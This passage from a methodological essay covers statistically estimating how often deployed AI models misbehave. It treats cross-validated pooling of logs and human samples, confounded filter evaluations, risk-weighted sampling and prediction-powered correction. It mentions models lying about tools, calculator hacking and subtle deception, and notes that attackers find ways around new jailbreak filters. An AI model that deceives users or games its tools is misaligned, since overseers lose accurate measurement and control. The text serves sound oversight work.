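With this λ, the typical error falls from 0.22 points to 0.15. But the developer doesn't know the bias, so has to choose λ by cross-validation. The bias is about 0.9 standard errors of the human-graded sample. At that size, combining the data helps on average, but less than it would with the ideal λ. With five-fold cross-validation, the typical error would be about 0.19 points.

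The automatic grader adds the equivalent of at most 2,475 more human-graded conversations, however many it labels. If a developer can grade another 2,500 conversations by hand, that would be better, because the result would be just as accurate as the ideal combination and have no bias.

Before a release, there are no real conversations with the new model to sample, though the developer could get some from a limited launch. Human-graded replies from a deployment simulation could substitute for them, but the cross-validation folds would then contain the simulation's errors. If the simulation nearly missed a behaviour, as OpenAI's did with calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, cross-validation would select a λ whose estimates also nearly miss it.

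### A behaviour too rare for the sample

Suppose instead that a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 2,000 has a 98% chance of containing no case. If it contains none, every fold has a rate of zero, and the λ that best predicts zero is 0. The combined estimate is then zero, even if the log contains hundreds of genuine cases.

The other 2% of samples almost always contain exactly one case, which gives a rate of 0.05%, fifty times too high. Four of the five folds have a rate of zero, and the log's rate is closer to zero than the rate in the rest of the sample. Cross-validation therefore sets λ to 1 and returns the log's rate. The method uses the log only when the sample contains a case, though the log is equally informative either way.

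The analyst should report an upper limit instead of zero. If none of 2,000 conversations contains the behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 0.15%, which is 150 times the true rate in this example.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio to show how weak the evidence from a test with no harmful outputs can be. The ratio measures how far such a test shifts the odds towards a harm rate of p/2 rather than p. Halving the odds that the rate is p takes about 138 prompts with no harmful outputs if p is 1%, but about 139,000 if p is one in 100,000. In the second case, 2,000 such prompts would reduce the odds by only 1%.

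Kaur's calculation also shows how red-team results can be useful without pooling. If an attack would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time, one failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts for a harm that occurs 0.1% of the time. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model gives no evidence, however high its success rate. But evaluators have to know both success rates, which they could perhaps estimate by trying the attack on models they deliberately made safe and unsafe.

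### The effect of a safeguard

Confounding can distort what a deployment log shows about whether a safeguard works, because developers often apply safeguards more strictly to users who seem risky. For example, a filter that halves the misbehaviour rate for everyone can look less effective than it is if the developer has switched it on mainly for risky accounts.

| Accounts | Share of use | Filter switched on | Rate without filter | Rate with filter |
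|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10% | 80% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary | 90% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.025% |

Applying the filter to everyone would reduce the misbehaviour rate from 0.145% to 0.073%. In the log, however, the rate is 0.33% for conversations with the filter and 0.07% for those without it, so the filter appears to make misbehaviour nearly five times as common.

A small randomised rollout avoids this confounding. The developer switches the filter on for a random half of a set of accounts and compares the two halves. With 20,000 accounts and one conversation from each, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 0.05 points. The log's bias is about 0.33 points, or seven standard errors, so the best λ is only 0.02. Cross-validation would limit the harm from the log's bias, but including the log would barely improve the estimate. The rollout is also too small to use alone, since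 an 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 65,000 accounts.

Adjustment could make the log more useful, and developers are better placed than doctors to adjust because they know the rule that switches the filter on. But if the rule is a strict cut-off on a risk score, every high-scoring account has the filter, so there are no similar accounts without it for comparison. A developer could build some chance into the rule, for example by switching the filter on for 95% of high-risk accounts and 50% of the others. Because the developer knows these probabilities, it could reweight the results to recover the average effect. If leaving any risky account unprotected is unacceptable, the developer could still randomise the order in which accounts receive a new safeguard.

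The filter should be randomly assigned by account rather than by conversation. Someone whose request the filter blocks may try again in a new conversation, and if that one has no filter, the filter will look more effective than it is.

The image-sharing platform Pinterest already combines randomised experiments with large logs in a similar way. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures how often users see certain kinds of content in about 100 experiments at a time. A language model labels a sample from the whole platform each day. The system uses these labels to estimate the share of items at each level of a cheap automatic score that belong to a category. It then applies those shares to the logged scores in every experiment, which avoids paying for new labels for each one.

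In about 300 checks, the 95% interval from the score-based method contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. The method did less well at measuring the effect of filters. In one experiment, filtering reduced the share of one category by 0.70 points and another by 0.31 according to direct labelling, but by 1.03 and 0.49 according to the score-based method. The method therefore overstated both effects by about half, although Xu and colleagues describe the effects as agreeing in sign and magnitude. One possible reason is that the filters removed items according to the same scores that the method used to measure the result. An AI developer whose safeguard relies on a classifier should probably measure the safeguard's effect with something other than that classifier.

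### Errors that cross-validation cannot detect

Cross-validation compares the log with the reference sample, so it cannot detect an error that affects both. If the automatic grader in the earlier example had also labelled the 2,000 sampled conversations, both sources would show a rate of about 1.2%. Because they agreed so closely, the analyst might give nearly all the weight to the log. The estimate would then look very precise but still be 0.2 percentage points too high. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their checks, where any error in the language model's labels affects both methods.

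Attackers create a different problem because they adapt. Suppose a new filter blocks the most popular jailbreak and the misbehaviour rate drops. The log and the reference sample from that month will match, but a month later attackers may have found a way around the filter. An analyst can partly allow for this by holding out the most recent weeks instead of random folds, so that the score measures how well older data predict newer data. But that score still doesn't measure how attackers will respond to a safeguard they haven't faced. A small rollout may also be misleading, because few attackers will adapt until the safeguard reaches most accounts.

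Records can also depend on each other. If 200 accounts each contribute ten conversations, and conversations from the same account have a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 conversations contain as much information as about 540 independent ones. Random folds would put conversations from the same account on both sides of each split, so the rest of the sample would seem to predict the held-out fold better than it should, and cross-validation would give the log too little weight. Keeping all of an account's conversations in one fold prevents this, unless one attacker is using many accounts. The analyst should also remove the sampled conversations from the log, to avoid the problem that the shared treated men caused in the job-training data.

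Finally, cross-validation penalises an estimate that is too low as much as one that is too high by the same amount. For a severe harm, an underestimate could be much worse. If each point of underestimation is nine times as bad as a point of overestimation, the best figure to act on is one that the true rate has only about a 10% chance of exceeding. For the sample of 2,000 with a measured rate of 1%, that figure is about 1.3%.

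It is simpler to combine the data in the usual way and allow for underestimates being worse than overestimates when making the decision, rather than when scoring the folds. This requires a trustworthy interval, which combined estimates often lack. Penalising underestimates more heavily in the scoring isn't enough, because the expected score separates into the noise of the held-out fold and the error of the estimate only when it uses squared distances. With an unequal penalty, the noise in a small fold would itself push the estimate upwards, by an amount that depends on the number of folds.

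### Sampling risky conversations more often

Evaluators can estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs without bias by sampling more heavily from the conversations most likely to contain it, provided that they know each conversation's chance of selection. They weight each sampled conversation by the inverse of that chance, so one with a 10% chance counts as ten and one with a 0.1% chance counts as a thousand. On average, the weighted total equals the true total. Williams and colleagues suggest this method as a future improvement to deployment simulation.

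The usual red-team tests can't be reweighted this way. The evaluators wrote or picked the prompts themselves, so each prompt's chance of entering the test is unknown. If they had drawn the same number of difficult prompts from real traffic and recorded each prompt's probability of selection, they could have estimated both the rate on difficult prompts and the overall rate.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. A risk score and the number of views determine each item's chance of selection, and a language model then labels the sampled items. Using the risk score made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy. The score affects only which items enter the sample, so a poor score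 makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less accurate in a simulation, the bias remained negligible but the confidence intervals widened by 63%.

The gain in precision is usually smaller than the gain in cases found. Suppose a log of a million conversations contains 1,000 cases of misbehaviour, and a risk score flags 10,000 conversations that include 900 of the cases. A developer can grade at most 2,000 conversations.

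| Flagged / unflagged conversations graded | Expected cases in the sample | Typical error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 1,980 (simple random sample) | 2 | 71% |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 90 | 33% |
| 447 / 1,553 (best split) | 40 | 29% |

Grading equal numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations finds 45 times as many cases as a simple random sample, but only halves the error in the estimated rate. Most of the remaining error comes from the 100 cases that the score did not flag. If one of them is graded under the equal split, it counts as 990 cases and nearly doubles the estimate. The best split for measuring the rate therefore takes more than three quarters of the graded conversations from the unflagged group.

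Very uneven weights can make estimates less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selecting items in proportion to their risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Using the fourth power of the score, which concentrates the sample heavily on the riskiest items, made the interval nearly three times as wide as using the score itself. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes dividing the data into groups and using unequal weights only within each group, which limits the effect of an unreliable score.

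Similar methods can make a model's rare outputs easier to study. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model relative to the altered one. This matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model, but periodically pauses its unfinished answers and devotes more of the sampling to those that seem more likely to lead to the rare output.

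These techniques estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. Evaluators still need a random or correctly weighted sample of real prompts to estimate how often it does so in ordinary use. A few typical prompts would not be enough, because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

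### Correcting automatic labels with human ones

When the main problem with the log is its automatic grader, there is a better method than choosing a weight for the whole log. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of automatic ones. People label a random sample, and the automatic grader labels both the sample and the rest of the log. The estimate is

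human rate in the sample + λ × (automatic rate in the log − automatic rate in the sample)

With λ = 0, the estimate is the human rate. With λ = 1, it is the automatic rate in the log plus the average difference between the human and automatic labels in the sample. As *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) explains, the estimate is unbiased for every λ because the two automatic rates have the same expected value, no matter how inaccurate the grader is. λ therefore affects only the variance, and the analyst can choose it without guessing a bias.

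Applied to the earlier example, with 2,000 human labels and 200,000 automatic ones, the method does better than even the ideal weighted average.

| Method | Typical error, percentage points | Biased? |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.22 | No |
| Weighted average, λ chosen by cross-validation | 0.19 | Yes |
| Weighted average, best λ | 0.15 | Yes |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.14 | No |
| Prediction-powered, best λ (about 0.74) | 0.13 | No |

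The improvement comes from having both labels for the same conversations. The two labels disagree on only about 0.4% of conversations, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the chance variation in the sample. Running one set of prompts with and without a safeguard relies on the same principle.

For rarer behaviours, the correction can increase the variance. Suppose the true rate is 0.01%, and the grader catches 90% of cases but wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations. False alarms would then far outnumber real cases, so using λ = 1 would give about ten times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone. The best λ is about 0.08, which reduces the variance by only about 7%.

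*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction-powered inference on four collections of text. On average, the method's estimates were closer to the result of having experts label every text than estimates from the available expert labels alone were. A related method, design-based supervised learning, usually did better still, but on one collection it did worse than the expert labels alone. It lets researchers select texts for expert labelling with unequal but known probabilities, so it could be combined with the sampling of risky conversations. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

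These tests concerned the link between a text's features and its label, so they don't give a minimum sample size for estimating rare misbehaviour. At a misbehaviour rate of 1%, even 2,000 human labels would include only about 20 cases. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) addresses a closer problem. It applies prediction-powered tests to certify the safety of a language model's answers with an imperfect automatic judge.

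Prediction-powered inference treats the human labels as correct. If people and the automatic grader both miss a subtle deception, the method doesn't correct the error. It also can't correct for conversations missing from the log, such as those of business customers, because they are missing from the human-labelled sample too.

### Learning weights from past releases

A single release gives little information about the bias of a test or simulation, but a developer with many past releases can compare earlier forecasts with what happened. Those past outcomes become the reference sample, and each release can serve as a fold. Williams and colleagues did a simple version of this when they fitted lines to the Challenging Prompts results, but each line was based on only three releases.

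Sharing one weight across categories provides more data for estimating it. We can try this with the rates Williams and colleagues published for nine categories of disallowed content. Suppose we forecast the logarithm of a new model's production rate as a weighted average of the logarithms of its simulated rate and the previous model's production rate, with weight λ on the simulation. Once a release's production rates are known, we can calculate the λ that would have given the smallest squared error.

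| Release | Best λ for the simulation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 |

A weight learned from GPT-5.2 alone would have produced poor forecasts for GPT-5.4. Fitting one λ to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 together gives about 0.8. Forecasts for GPT-5.4 with that weight would typically have been wrong by a factor of 1.7, about the same as using the simulation alone and better than the factor of 2.0 from using the previous rate. But this result depends on the forecast for extremism in GPT-5.1, where the production rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000. Without that forecast, the shared λ falls to about 0.4.

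A shared weight also assumes that the simulation is about equally reliable in every category. For the other 11 categories in GPT-5.4, which include lying about tools and calculator hacking, the best λ is about 0.2. Leaving out calculator hacking raises it to about 0.75. A developer would probably need separate weights for behaviours that depend on tools, and many more releases to estimate them. Each improvement to the simulation also makes earlier forecasts less relevant, unless the developer can rerun the new simulation on the old models.

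*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more developed version of this idea for a different problem. It predicts where a new model would rank if people compared its answers with those of older models, when only automatic judges have made the comparisons. For each judge, the method uses past comparisons to estimate how strongly the judge responds to differences that matter to people, and how features such as an answer's length bias it. The method then corrects the judge's verdicts on the new model. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, it gave more accurate scores than the competing methods.

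The correction works if each judge treats the new model as it treated the old ones, and if the new answers have features that also appeared in the old data. Both conditions could fail for a safety grader. A new model might deceive users in a way that no earlier model did, and the past labels would then have no examples that show how the grader errs on such cases. Zhou and colleagues also prove that more automatic comparisons can't remove the uncertainty in the human scores used for calibration. Similarly, the number of past cases that people have checked limits how precisely a misbehaviour rate can be estimated.
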